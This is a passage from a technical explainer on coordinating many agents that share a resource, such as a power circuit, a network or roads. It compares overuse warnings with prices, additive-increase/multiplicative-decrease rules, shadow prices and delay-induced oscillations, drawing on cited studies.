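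Larger models do not necessarily do better. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of three or four larger commercial models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and a benchmark of roughly 26% to 31% for agents that choose independently. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other settings, so model size may not have caused the gap between them.

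### Planning tests at several sizes

Adding seven cars to a car park with seven cars and two charging points doubles N and cuts C/N from 0.29 to 0.14. A tester who sees more overloads cannot tell whether the larger N or the smaller C/N caused them. To separate these effects, one series of tests should add charging points along with the cars: 7 cars with 2 points, 70 with 20, and 700 with 200. Another series should keep the number of cars fixed and vary the number of points.

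The tester can also use the first series to check whether the cars act independently. If they do, and each tries with probability 2/7, demand should typically deviate from its average by 60% with 7 cars, 19% with 70 and 6% with 700. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of cars' decisions would keep the deviation above about 16%, however many cars there were. The tester should repeat each run from different starting conditions, since the minority game shows that they can change the outcome.

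Tests with few agents can roughly locate some thresholds, but they make the change at the threshold look more gradual than it is in larger groups. Chong and colleagues consider a minority game in which agents with a weaker model choose the same side 60% of the time, while agents with a stronger model choose the opposite side 80% of the time. The stronger model is an advantage only until so many agents use it that the side they favor becomes the majority. In a very large group, this happens when 25% of agents use the stronger model. The threshold is 30% with 11 agents and 26% with 101. With 11 agents the advantage fades gradually as more agents use the stronger model, whereas with 101 it turns into a loss almost at once.

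The designer has to choose the agents' settings again for each number of agents, including how much history they use, how strongly they correct an error, how often they experiment and how likely they are to try. Settings from a test with ten agents can serve as a first guess for a hundred, but they have to be tested again. If a test at full size is impossible, the designer should run at least two smaller ones that differ tenfold in size, because a single test cannot show whether the relative swings shrink as agents are added.

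## Choosing between an overuse warning and a price

An agent in a large system can't tell from changes in its own power that the group is using too much, but an aggregator that measures total use can tell every agent. *Demand Control Management in Microgrids* adds an aggregator to the circuit and compares three policies: no signal, an overuse warning, and a price with two levels. Kühnlenz and colleagues released the study in 2016, and the *IEEE Systems Journal* published it in 2018.

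### The warning in the circuit

The aggregator broadcasts a warning whenever the agents average more than the optimal 100 resistors each. The agents respond to it as they do to their neighbours' restraint. An agent whose last action raised its power by the minimum gain still repeats that action, but any other agent removes a resistor while the warning is on.

Suppose an agent has 150 resistors in a system of 1,000 agents, the minimum gain is 0.5%, and total use is steady but too high:

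| The agent's last action | Change in its power | Its next action during a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Added a resistor | +0.67% | Adds another |
| Did nothing | About 0 | Removes one |
| Removed a resistor | −0.67% | Removes another |

An agent that still benefits from adding resistors therefore keeps adding them until it has about 200, or fewer if many others are adding too. The warning mainly affects the other agents, which would otherwise remove a resistor only by copying their neighbours or because of a random draw.

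With the warning, average utilisation was close to the optimum regardless of the number of agents, both on the ring and on the Watts-Strogatz network, which has random shortcuts. Without a signal, average utilisation was not as high for any number of agents.

The circuit is an easy test for a warning. Each agent changes its use by only one resistor per step, so even if every agent obeys at once, average use falls by about 1%, which barely affects the power delivered. Kühnlenz and colleagues also assume the warning is reliable and include no delay in the model. They acknowledge that signals to a whole system often destabilise it.

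To estimate roughly how much delay the circuit could tolerate, suppose that every agent adds a resistor at each step until it receives the warning, then removes one at each step until the warning ends. If the warning starts and ends 10 steps late, the average swings between 90 and 110 resistors, and utilisation never falls below 99.7%. With a delay of 50 steps, utilisation falls as low as 89% in each swing, and with a delay of 90 steps it falls as low as 33%.

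### A price with two levels

Under the price policy, each agent tries to maximise its benefit, which is the value it gets from power minus what it pays. Kühnlenz and colleagues set the value of P units of power at

ωP − (α/2)P²

up to the point where P = ω/α, beyond which extra power is worth nothing to the agent. They set α at 0.2 for everyone and spread ω evenly between 2.00 and 2.10, so that some agents value power slightly more than others. A unit of power costs 0.2 while total use is at or below the optimum, and 5 when it is above.

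One more unit of power is worth ω − αP to an agent. The agent therefore wants more power until that value falls to the price, p, which happens at

P = (ω − p)/α

For an agent with the middle value of ω, 2.05, this gives:

| Price per unit | Units the agent wants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.25 |
| 0.2 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 |

At a price of 5, even the first unit costs more than twice what it is worth to the agent. Any price above 2.10 would have the same effect on every agent, so this price works almost like an on/off command.

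Unlike the warning, the upper price gives a selfish agent a reason to cut back. An agent that gives up a unit of power loses at most 2.10 in value and saves 5.

The lower price may not restrain the agents at all. If the source has the same voltage as in the runs without a signal, each agent receives only 0.125 units of power at the shared optimum, far less than the 9.25 it wants. All the agents would then want to add resistors until total use passed the optimum, and to remove them as soon as it did.

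Utilisation was much better with the price than without a signal. Systems of intermediate size, which had gone through waves of restraint and overuse, were about as stable under the price as under the warning. But the communication network still affected the outcome, especially in small systems.

Kühnlenz and colleagues found it much harder to choose settings that gave a stable result with the price than with the warning. When the agents want more power in total than the source can deliver, the outcome depends heavily on the two price levels and on how much the agents value power. An upper price of 1, for example, would restrain agents receiving 9 units each, but not agents receiving 0.125. The designer therefore has to know what power is worth to the agents to set the price, whereas the warning requires only the total and the optimum.

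Anyone who rebuilds the price model also has to decide how to measure an agent's gain. In the original circuit, the gain is the change in power divided by the previous power. The previous power is always positive, but an agent's benefit can be negative. For an agent with 0.125 units of power, the benefit falls from 0.23 to −0.37 when the price rises. If the agent then removes one of its 100 resistors, its benefit improves to about −0.367. Dividing this improvement by the previous benefit gives a gain of −1%, so the agent would treat the improvement as a loss. Kühnlenz and colleagues do not specify how their agents handle this case.

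The comparison provides little evidence about prices in general because it leaves out their main advantage, which is that the users who value a resource most can keep using it while others cut back. The agents' values differ by no more than 5%, and the upper price exceeds all of them. A clinic with an ω of 6 would still want 5 units at a price of 5, but the study includes no such user. The study also favors the warning, because the agents' decision rule makes them obey it.

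### Whether people obey a warning

A selfish agent would gain by ignoring the warning. Suppose nine agents in a group of ten obey it and the tenth calculates its best reply. The nine keep cutting back until they have one resistor each. The tenth then does best with 1,009 resistors and receives 99% of the power. Utilisation is above 99.9%, so the system would appear to be working almost perfectly to an aggregator that monitored only the total.

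Kühnlenz and colleagues point to the traffic-light system on Eigg, a Scottish island with its own small power network, as a real example of such a warning. *Transition Pathways for Decarbonisation and Self Sufficiency on the Isle of Eigg* (Rawat, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a light at the pier that changes from green to red when renewable power is low. The Independent reported that when a drought left the hydroelectric generators short of water, the advice was to avoid high-power appliances such as toasters. Maggie Fyffe, a resident who worked for the island's trust when the network opened, told The Herald that people respond to such requests.

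This evidence comes from what residents say, not from measurements of demand before and after a warning. Eigg also has advantages that the circuit's agents lack. The residents own the supplier, and there are so few of them that each one noticeably affects the balance between supply and demand, as Rawat and colleagues note. A household that ignores the red light still cannot exceed its 5-kilowatt limit for long because, according to Ashden, its supply cuts out and stays off until the maintenance team restores it.

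Some residents told Rawat and colleagues that only the red light seemed to work. Two said they knew when to cut back but would also like to know when there was power to spare, which Eigg Electric uses to heat community buildings. The warning in the circuit is limited in the same way. It makes agents cut back during overuse but does not prompt them to use more when there is capacity to spare.

A price that varied with supply could provide both kinds of information, but the islanders had mixed views about it. Some liked the idea of seeing more clearly how their energy system and their own use were changing. Others wanted stability and would not have welcomed even a tariff that changed twice a year. Some also worried about their privacy, because a variable price might require smart meters.

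Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, measured how households respond to requests and prices. They randomly divided 691 households near Kyoto into three groups. One group received messages asking them to save electricity during peak hours, such as 1 to 4 p.m. on certain summer days. Another received no request but paid one of three higher prices during the same hours. The third was a control group.

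| | Messages | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in peak use | 8% at first | 14% at the lowest price, 17% at the highest |
| After repeated use | No clear difference from the control group | Little weakening |
| After the experiment ended | No lasting effect | Households continued to save |

The messages regained their original effect after a break of about three months. The participants were volunteers who received a payment and free equipment, so other households might respond differently. However, the participants resembled a random sample of people in the area in most measured respects.

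These results are a problem for a system that relies on frequent warnings. The circuit's agents keep drifting past the optimum, so the aggregator has to warn them repeatedly. They obey every time, but the Japanese households soon stopped responding to repeated requests.

A rare emergency is different. On 6 September 2022, California's electricity demand reached a record 51,426 megawatts, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, even though the grid operator, CAISO, had already asked people to save power. About an hour after that peak, the state sent an emergency text alert. Demand fell by 2,385 megawatts within 20 minutes, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance*. The drop was almost 5% of the day's peak, though some of it may have come from formal demand-reduction schemes, which the operator had also activated.

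### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

Even if everyone obeys a warning, the designer still has to decide how much each user should cut. If two of the circuit's agents have 150 and 50 resistors and both obey, they have 149 and 49 after one step and 148 and 48 after two. Total use falls, but the gap between them stays at 100.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, worked out how users of a computer network can share it efficiently and fairly using only a two-valued signal. When a network carries too much traffic, queues grow and it eventually loses data. In their scheme, the network sets one bit in the header of each packet to 1 if overloaded and 0 if it has room. Users do not know the network's capacity, how many other users there are or how much they send.

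Their solution is additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Every user adds the same fixed amount to its load each round while there is room, and cuts its load by the same percentage when there is a warning.

Suppose that two users share a capacity of 100, one with a load of 80 and the other with 10. Each adds 5 per round and halves its load whenever the total exceeds 100:

| | User A | User B | Total | Gap |
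|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| First warning, after two rounds | 90 | 20 | 110 | 70 |
| After halving | 45 | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second warning, five rounds later | 70 | 35 | 105 | 35 |
| After halving | 35 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Third warning, five rounds later | 60 | 42.5 | 102.5 | 17.5 |
| After halving | 30 | 21.25 | 51.25 | 8.75 |

Adding 5 to both loads leaves the gap between them unchanged, but each warning makes both users halve their loads, which halves the gap. The users therefore approach equal shares without knowing anything about each other. The total also keeps returning to capacity, because the users add load when the total is too low and cut it when the total is too high.

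The ratio between the loads changes at different times than the gap between them does. Halving both loads at the first warning leaves the ratio at 4.5 to 1. The next five additions reduce it to 2 to 1, because 5 extra units are a larger proportional increase for the smaller user. Chiu and Jain measure fairness with an index that depends on the ratios between loads. The index equals 1 when all users have the same load and 1/n when one of n users has everything. In the example, it rises from 0.62 at the start to 0.97 after the third warning.

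The other ways of combining the two kinds of change do not lead to equal shares:

| While there is room | During a warning | Effect on two unequal users |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount | Subtract a fixed amount | The gap stays the same |
| Increase by a percentage | Cut by a percentage | The ratio stays the same |
| Increase by a percentage | Subtract a fixed amount | The gap and the ratio both grow |
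| Add a fixed amount | Cut by a percentage | The gap and the ratio both shrink |

A more complicated cut could equalise the loads faster. For example, if each user halved its load and added 5, a load of 80 would fall to 45 and a load of 10 would stay the same. But a load of 4 would rise to 7, so a network with many small users could become more overloaded after a warning. Users who do not know the total cannot rule this out, so Chiu and Jain require every user to reduce its load during a warning. This requirement and fairness together leave a pure percentage cut as the only option among the simple rules they analyse.

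A smaller cut leaves less capacity unused but closes the gap more slowly. In the example, the total eventually swings between about 50 and 100, with an average of about 75, so a quarter of the capacity goes unused. If the users cut their loads by a tenth instead of a half, the average would be about 95, but the gap would take seven warnings to halve instead of one, and more than twice as many rounds.

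How much each user should add per round depends on the number of users. Two users who each add 5 raise the total by 10 per round, but twenty users raise it by 100, which could take it from just under capacity to almost double capacity in one round. Each of the twenty could add only 0.5 if the overshoot is to stay within 10. Chiu and Jain leave open whether users should try to estimate how many others there are, since a wrong guess could make the system less stable.

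Chiu and Jain also assume that all users receive the same signal and react to it in the same round. This helps in their model because the users' loads become more equal only if both users cut. If only user B received the second warning in the example, the loads would go from 70 and 35 to 70 and 17.5, and the gap would grow. Chiu and Jain caution that they cannot guarantee convergence when users receive feedback at very different times, and that longer delays make the feedback less useful. Classic versions of TCP, the protocol that regulates much of the internet's traffic, follow the same basic rule in conditions that fit these assumptions less well, usually with a lost packet as the warning.

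The rule also depends on users' cooperation. Suppose both users have reached 50, and user B starts to ignore the warnings and adds 5 every round. User A still halves its load at each warning. After ten rounds, B has a load of 100 and A has about 4. From then on, B alone fills the network, so the warning never ends and A's load halves every round. If A also ignored the warnings, the total would grow by 10 per round until the network began to lose data. To prevent this, the operator has to limit B's use, as on Eigg, or charge for it.

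## Setting and adjusting a price

A user who ignores an overuse warning harms everyone else and pays nothing for it. A price corrects this if it equals the harm that one more unit of use does to the other users. Economists call these charges Pigouvian taxes, after Arthur Pigou, who analysed them in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

In the pasture with ten herdsmen, an extra animal leaves its owner 0.8 better off and the others 1.8 worse off in total. If the owner has to pay 1.8 for the animal, his gain becomes a loss of 1, equal to the group's loss. With the same charge, a better animal that brought in 3 instead of 1 would leave both the owner and the group 1 better off, and a selfish owner would rightly add it. The charge gives the owner the same incentive as a difference reward, but it also works on agents that nobody can program.

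### The charge that supports the optimum in the circuit

The price in Kühnlenz and colleagues' simulation switches between two levels, one that restrains hardly any agents and one that restrains all of them. The calculations below are for a single constant charge intended to hold the circuit at its optimum. They are new, use the published power formula rather than the simulation results, and assume that every unit of power is worth the same to an agent.

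A charge on power gives such agents no reason to change their number of resistors. If a unit of power is worth 1 and costs 0.4, the agent keeps 0.6 of every unit, so it still does best with the number of resistors that gives it the most power. The charge has to be on resistors, because they lower the voltage for everybody else.

Suppose that every agent has *a* resistors. One more resistor lowers the power of each other agent by

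2 · P_typ · aμ / (N(a + μ)³)

There are N − 1 other agents, and at the optimum *a* equals μ. The total harm to them, and therefore the right charge per resistor, is

P_typ(1 − 1/N) / (4μ)

An agent alone on the circuit pays nothing, since it bears all the harm itself. The charge is 50% of P_typ/(4μ) with two agents and 99.9% with a thousand. If all the others have μ resistors, an agent that pays this charge also does best with μ. The charge makes the shared optimum the only Nash equilibrium. Without it, the circuit has no finite equilibrium.

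The operator does not need to get the charge exactly right. In a large system, agents that pay *k* times the right charge settle at μ(2/√k − 1) resistors each, and utilisation is 2√k − k:

| Charge, compared with the right one | Resistors per agent (μ = 100) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 300 | 75% |
| Half | 183 | 91% |
| 10% too low | 111 | 99.7% |
| Right | 100 | 100% |
| 10% too high | 91 | 99.8% |
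| Double | 41 | 83% |
| Four times | 0 | 0% |

A charge that is 10% too low raises use by about 11% but reduces total power by only 0.3%. Large errors do more harm when the charge is too high. At a quarter of the right charge, the agents still get three quarters of the possible power, while at four times the right charge they stop using the circuit.

### Why agents may never settle at that equilibrium

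The table shows where the agents would be in equilibrium, but not that they would get there. With 1,000 agents at the optimum, and units scaled so that each receives 100 units of power, each agent pays 99.9 for its resistors and has a net benefit of 0.1. That benefit would fall to zero if the agent disconnected all its resistors, and to almost exactly zero if it doubled them. One agent in a large system hardly affects the voltage, so its payoff is almost linear in its own use and, at the right charge, almost flat.

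A small change in what the others do tilts the line, and the agent's best reply then moves a long way:

| Average resistors of the other 999 agents | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 99 | About 600 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 1, the minimum |

If all the agents start at 99 resistors and calculate their best replies at the same moment, they jump to about 600 each, drop to one, jump to about 36,000, and then alternate between one and 36,000 indefinitely. Utilisation alternates between about 1% and 4%, even though the charge is exactly right. Agents that change one resistor at a time would avoid these jumps, but software that optimises quickly would not, so more capable agents are harder to steer in this respect.

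If every unit is worth the same, the charge determines the total but not how much any one agent should take. But most users value the first kettle more than the fifth heater, so they want a definite amount at each price.

### Finding the price by trial

The theory of network utility maximisation builds on such users. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to share the capacity of communication networks, and its two standard sources are Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, and Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*. The aim is to maximise the total value that users get without exceeding capacity. Calculating the answer centrally would require knowing how much every user values every amount. Low and Lapsley's method replaces that knowledge with a repeated exchange:

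1. The operator announces a price per unit.
2. Each user takes the amount that maximises its own value minus what it pays.
3. The operator measures the total, raises the price in proportion to any excess over capacity, and lowers it in the same proportion if capacity is left over. The price never falls below zero.

The next price is p + γ(D − C), where p is the current price, D is total demand, C is capacity and γ is the step size, which the designer chooses.

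Suppose that a clinic and a house share a supply of 10 units. The clinic's first unit is worth 12 to it and the house's first unit is worth 8, and in both cases the value of a further unit falls steadily by 1 for each unit used. At a price p the clinic wants 12 − p units and the house wants 8 − p. With a starting price of 2, the exchange goes as follows:

| Round | Price, step 0.25 | Total demand | Price, step 1 | Total demand |
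|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 11.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 10.75 | 8 | 4 |

With the small step, the error halves every round and the price approaches 5, at which the clinic takes 7 units and the house 3. With the large step, the price alternates between 2 and 8 indefinitely. The average price is still 5 and average demand equals supply, but demand exceeds supply in one round and uses less than half of it in the next.

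At a price of 5, both users value their last unit at 5, so moving a unit from one to the other would not raise their total value. That total is 79, compared with 75 if each took 5 units. The price is also what a little more capacity would be worth to the users, which is why Kelly and colleagues call it a shadow price. An operator who can add capacity for less than 5 a unit should do so.

In Kelly's version of the exchange, users decide how much to pay and accept the capacity the network allocates, whereas in Low and Lapsley's version they decide how much capacity to take and pay what the network charges. Kelly and colleagues show that their algorithms extend additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the rule that Chiu and Jain derived, to large networks. For TCP Reno, one of the classic versions of TCP, *Control of communication networks* (2008) reports that a sender's rate is proportional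 to 1/(T√p), where p is the share of packets lost and T is the round-trip time. A sender would choose this rate if p were a price and it valued a rate x at −1/(T²x). Senders on short routes therefore behave as if extra capacity were worth more to them, and halving T at the same loss rate doubles the sending rate.

Nobody decided that traffic on short routes matters more. It is a side effect of the rule.

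No money changes hands in this case, so the "price" restrains only software that obeys it. The same mathematics applies to a real charge, which gives selfish users a reason to respond, and to a number that well-behaved programs treat as if it were a charge. The price does not need a separate channel. In a later refinement that Low and Lapsley describe, the network marks some packets with a single bit, and each sender can estimate a graded price from the marks if the network sends this signal often enough.

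### Step size, system size and delay

Low and Lapsley prove that the exchange reaches the best allocation if the step is smaller than 2 divided by the product of three numbers: the largest change in any user's demand when the price changes by one unit, the number of users on the busiest link, and the number of links on the longest route. For the clinic and the house these are 1, 2 and 1, so the limit is 1, the step at which the endless swing began.

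The same condition explains why the circuit is hard to price. If each unit is worth nearly as much to a user as the last, a tiny change in price produces a large change in demand, and the permitted step shrinks towards zero. Low and Lapsley rule this case out by assumption.

The limit on the step also depends on the number of users. Ten clinics and ten houses that share 100 units have the same ideal price of 5, but the limit falls from 1 to 0.1. If the designer keeps the step of 0.25 that worked for two users and starts at 4.9, the price goes to 5.4, then 3.4, then 11.4, and the error quadruples each round. One remedy is to respond to the excess as a fraction of capacity. A rule that adds 2.5 times the excess divided by capacity behaves identically for two users and for twenty, as long as capacity grows in proportion to the number of users.

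*Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025) studies a price that depends on load relative to capacity and reaches users after a delay. In its model, stability depends on how strongly users respond to the price and how steeply the price rises with load, but not on capacity. By its simplified formula, with one choice of these settings, a load that starts 9% too high is next about 6% too low and then 4% too high. With the same users and a much steeper price, each error is about twice the one before.

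Low and Lapsley claimed that their method also converges when users and links act at different times on outdated information, as long as the delays have an upper limit. Karbowski (2002) found an error in that proof and repaired it in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*. In the corrected version, the largest safe step shrinks as the longest delay grows. When delays are long, doubling them roughly halves the largest safe step.

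*Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (2026) shows that in markets where prices respond to randomly sampled agents, a fixed step size leaves an error proportional to that size, while steps that shrink over time remove the error. But shrinking steps, which suit a fixed situation, make the operator slow to react when demand changes. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026), which uses shadow prices to divide requests among copies of AI models, proves that the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the proof assumes that conditions stay the same throughout.

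Demand also exceeds capacity while the price is still rising, as in every round of the small-step example. A data network can hold the excess in a queue for a while, but an overloaded power supply may fail. *Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (2026) deals with this by adding a second message. Each server broadcasts a price, the traffic sources propose changes, and the servers then broadcast a limit on how far all the sources may move towards their proposals. No server exceeds its safe load in any round, provided that every source respects the limit.

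An operator may be able to tell when a system is close to oscillating. In *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, Grassi (2026) analyses a simple model in which agents respond to incentives that depend on accumulated past imbalances. The system oscillates above a critical strength of feedback, and just below that strength it recovers more slowly from disturbances and varies more. The clinic and the house behave similarly. A price error takes about three rounds to halve with a step of 0.9, and 34 rounds with a step of 0.99. Grassi chose the model for its simplicity and did not fit it to data, so an operator can use it to decide what to watch for but not to set a threshold.

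### Users large enough to influence the price

So far each user has treated the price as given. A large user may notice that asking for less lowers the price of everything it still buys.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) calculates how much harm this can do under a bidding scheme that Kelly proposed. Each user offers a payment, the price is the sum of the payments divided by capacity, and each user receives its payment divided by the price. If the clinic offers 35 and the house 15, the price is 5 and they receive 7 and 3 units, which is the best allocation.

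Users who anticipate their influence on the price bid less. A user with a share *s* of the capacity acts as if each further unit were worth only 1 − *s* times its true value. In the example, the clinic gets 6 units and the house gets 4, at a price of 2.4. The total value falls only from 79 to 78, but the operator's revenue falls from 50 to 24.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the total value in a Nash equilibrium is never less than three quarters of the maximum. The result requires at least two users, a fixed capacity and one price for everybody. Each user's value must not be negative when the user receives nothing, and it must rise smoothly with the amount received, never at an increasing rate.

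In the worst case, one user values each unit at 1 and a great many small users value it at about one half. All the capacity should go to the first user, but that user takes only half of it to keep the price down. The total value is then ½ + ½ × ½, or 75% of the maximum. The proof also shows that if the largest user ends up with a share *s*, the loss is at most *s*(1 − *s*), which is 25% for a share of one half, 9% for a tenth and 0.1% for a thousandth. The loss is therefore small on a network of a thousand similar households, but it can be large if a factory uses the same network.

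In the circuit, agents choose a quantity instead of a payment. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) study that arrangement in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, with a price equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. If this cost rises linearly with total use, users who anticipate their influence on the price reduce the surplus (total value minus the cost of supply) by at most a third of its maximum. For other cost curves, the loss has no general limit. The harm done by an extra resistor is not linear, so the guarantee does not cover the circuit. No agent can change a constant charge, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot adapt to changing demand.

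### A path of future prices for 500,000 agents

Adjusting a price by trial takes many rounds, and some decisions must be made sooner. Stock that a retailer orders today reaches its warehouse weeks later, when changing the price no longer helps. The Amazon study *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) therefore broadcasts a sequence of future costs.

The agents are programs that each decide how much of one product to order, and they share the capacity to receive deliveries. A planner announces a cost per unit of that capacity for each of the next 26 weeks, and each program weighs this cost against its expected sales. The planner needs to answer two questions quickly: how much the programs will order under a proposed path of costs, and which path would keep them within a given capacity. Simulating every product again for each proposal is too slow, so Wang and colleagues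 trained two neural networks, one for each question.

The answers depend on who the agents are. Raising the price from 8 to 9 makes the clinic in the earlier example use one unit less, but has no effect on the house, which already uses nothing. In the retailer's case, a minority of products respond very strongly to the cost, and the mix of products changes over time. The networks therefore use a summary of the population, which they build by condensing the last 64 weeks of each product's history, sorting the products into ten groups by demand, and combining the groups with their shares of the total. Wang and colleagues deliberately varied the mix of products during training.

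They compared this design with one that saw only totals for the whole population. In simulations of one year with 50 different capacity plans, the cost-setting networks exceeded capacity as follows:

| Average weekly demand per product | Average excess, totals only | Average excess, with population summary | Weeks more than 10% over, totals only | Weeks more than 10% over, with population summary |
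|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 86 (the usual mix) | 2.0% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 635 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 32% | 17% |

The summary helps most when the population is most skewed toward high demand compared with the usual one, though one week in six is still well over the limit. Setting costs directly also worked better than searching for them with the forecasting network. With the usual mix, the search left an average excess of 4.2%.

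A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to set costs for 500,000. This is encouraging for large systems, because the planner needs a representative sample rather than a record of every agent. But Wang and colleagues found the figure by experiment and have no theory of how large a sample another system would need.

They also tested the forecasting network on real deliveries, after training it only in simulation. Its average error was 15.2% without a capacity limit and 11.1% when the target was 20% lower. A simple correction based on early real data reduced these errors to 9.8% and 6.9%. The network that sets the costs has not been tested on real deliveries, so the figures for excess deliveries come only from simulation.

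One company designs all the programs and sets the costs, and the programs never change their decision rules. The costs are entries in an internal calculation, and no program can gain by manipulating them. Independent firms, by contrast, could learn how the planner reacts and order less for a while to bring the announced costs down. The design shows that one broadcast can steer a very large and varied population of obedient agents, but it doesn't solve the problem of selfish agents that Johari and Tsitsiklis describe.

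### Who can pay, what users value and who sets the price

The theory adds up values in money, an assumption that Johari and Tsitsiklis state openly. Much of the moral case for the resulting allocation depends on it. Suppose the clinic were a rich household heating a swimming pool, and the house a poor one heating a bedroom. If they were willing to pay the same amounts as before, the price would still give 7 units to the pool and 3 to the bedroom, and this would still be the best allocation under the theory.

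Returning the revenue helps. The next table counts each user's value from its units, minus what it pays and plus any refund:

| | Clinic, or pool | House, or bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units each, no charge | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Price of 5, operator keeps the revenue | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| Price of 5, users share the revenue equally | 49.5 | 29.5 |

With equal refunds, both users do better than with equal shares. The poorer household in effect sells part of its share to the richer one. If the operator keeps the money, both do much worse, although the allocation is equally "efficient". The refund must not depend noticeably on a user's own payment, or it would cancel part of the price, but this is easy to arrange in a large group. A refund at the end of the year is little use to a household that cannot pay for heating in January, and a free basic allowance may serve it better.

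What happens to the revenue matters even more in the circuit. The right charge takes all but 1/N of the value of an agent's power, which is 99.9% for a thousand agents. If the operator keeps the revenue instead of refunding it, the charge solves the overuse but leaves every agent worse off than in the overused circuit with 2,000 resistors each, where they get 18% of the possible power without paying.

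Under Low and Lapsley's method, the operator never learns what users value and does not need to, because the amounts they take show it how to adjust the price. In the circuit, the operator could raise the charge whenever the average exceeded 100 resistors and lower it whenever the average fell short, which requires no more measurement than an overuse warning. The operator does need some limit on how sharply users respond, because the safe size of each price change depends on it. A cautious guess slows the adjustment, and an optimistic one can cause the swings described above. Automatic appliances make the limit harder to guess, because many of them may wait for the same low price and then start together.

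It also matters who sets the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis assume a manager who charges everyone the same and always tries to allocate the whole capacity. An owner who wants revenue may earn more by leaving some capacity unused. If the supply for the clinic and the house grew from 10 units to 14, the efficient price would fall to 3 and bring in 42. By keeping the price at 5, the owner would collect 50 and leave 4 units idle, and the users' total value would be 79 instead of 95. The owner could blame the high price on scarcity, and users who see only the price could not tell whether that was true. They would need to see total use and capacity too, or own the supplier, as the residents of Eigg do.

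## Preventing agents from all reacting at once

Every agent receives the same warning or price, so agents that follow similar rules may all make the same change at once. This can make matters worse even if the signal is correct and every agent wants the system to run well.

### How an accurate report causes a jam

Suppose that 60% of drivers are again on the left road, and that every driver learns both roads' travel times in the evening. The result the next day depends on how many of the left-road drivers switch:

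| Left-road drivers who switch | Next split, left to right | Mean trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60:40 | 61.6 minutes |
| One sixth | 50:50 | 60 minutes |
| One third | 40:60 | 61.6 minutes |
| Half | 30:70 | 66.4 minutes |
| All | 0:100 | 100 minutes |

The report helps if fewer than a third of the left-road drivers act on it, and does harm if more do. If everyone always takes the road that was faster the day before, the jam switches roads every day.

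When reports arrive late, even a well-judged response can go wrong. Suppose that each day just enough drivers switch to even out the split in the latest report, and that the roads have been at 60:40 for two days. The share of drivers on the left road then changes as follows:

| Day | Current report, full correction | Report one day late, full correction | Report one day late, half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
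| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% | 50% |

If the report is late and drivers correct the full imbalance, the split is even after one day. But the drivers then receive another report of 60:40 and correct the imbalance again, so the split keeps swinging. If they correct only half of the reported imbalance, the swings die out. Longer delays require smaller corrections. The swings die out only if drivers correct less than 100% of the reported imbalance when reports are one day late, less than 62% when they are two days late, and less than 15% when they are ten days late.

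### Old information about computers and queues

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg modeled the effects of delay in what they called computational ecologies, large collections of programs that compete for resources such as processors. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (Youssefmir and Huberman, 1995) describes the model and tests it further. Each agent chooses between two resources whose payoffs depend on how many agents use them. It reconsiders its choice at random moments, judging the payoffs with some error and from old information. If the information is current and exact, the agents settle at a Nash equilibrium. If it is delayed, their choices can swing back and forth, sometimes chaotically.

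Random timing alone does not prevent a synchronised reaction. The agents in this model reconsider independently, but those deciding at different moments can still all be responding to the same outdated information. According to the model's equation, with the payoffs and error that Youssefmir and Huberman used, lasting swings begin when the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the average time between an agent's decisions. In their main example, the shortest delay was five times that average.

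To remedy this, Hogg and Huberman let agents choose between strategies that use information of different ages, and made the more rewarding strategies spread. In a calculation for a very large group, 99% of the agents started out using the freshest information available. The agents' choices swung back and forth at first, but settled once enough of them had moved to other strategies.

Youssefmir and Huberman then simulated 5,000 agents and found that sudden bursts of large swings interrupted the calm. Many different mixes of strategies keep the system steady, so the mix drifts at random among them until it reaches one that makes the system unstable. Agents then switch to strategies that do better during the swings, and calm returns. When agents changed strategies more often, the bursts came more frequently but ended sooner. A short test could fall entirely within a calm period and miss the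 bursts.

*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) studies a simpler case, in which tasks arrive at a group of servers and each task joins one server's queue. A board shows the length of every queue, but the servers update it only at intervals. Joining the shortest queue works best when the board is current. With 100 servers at 90% of capacity, joining the queue listed as shortest does worse than choosing at random, even if the intervals are very short, because all the tasks that arrive between two updates join the same few queues, which soon become the longest. Simulations with eight servers gave a similar pattern.

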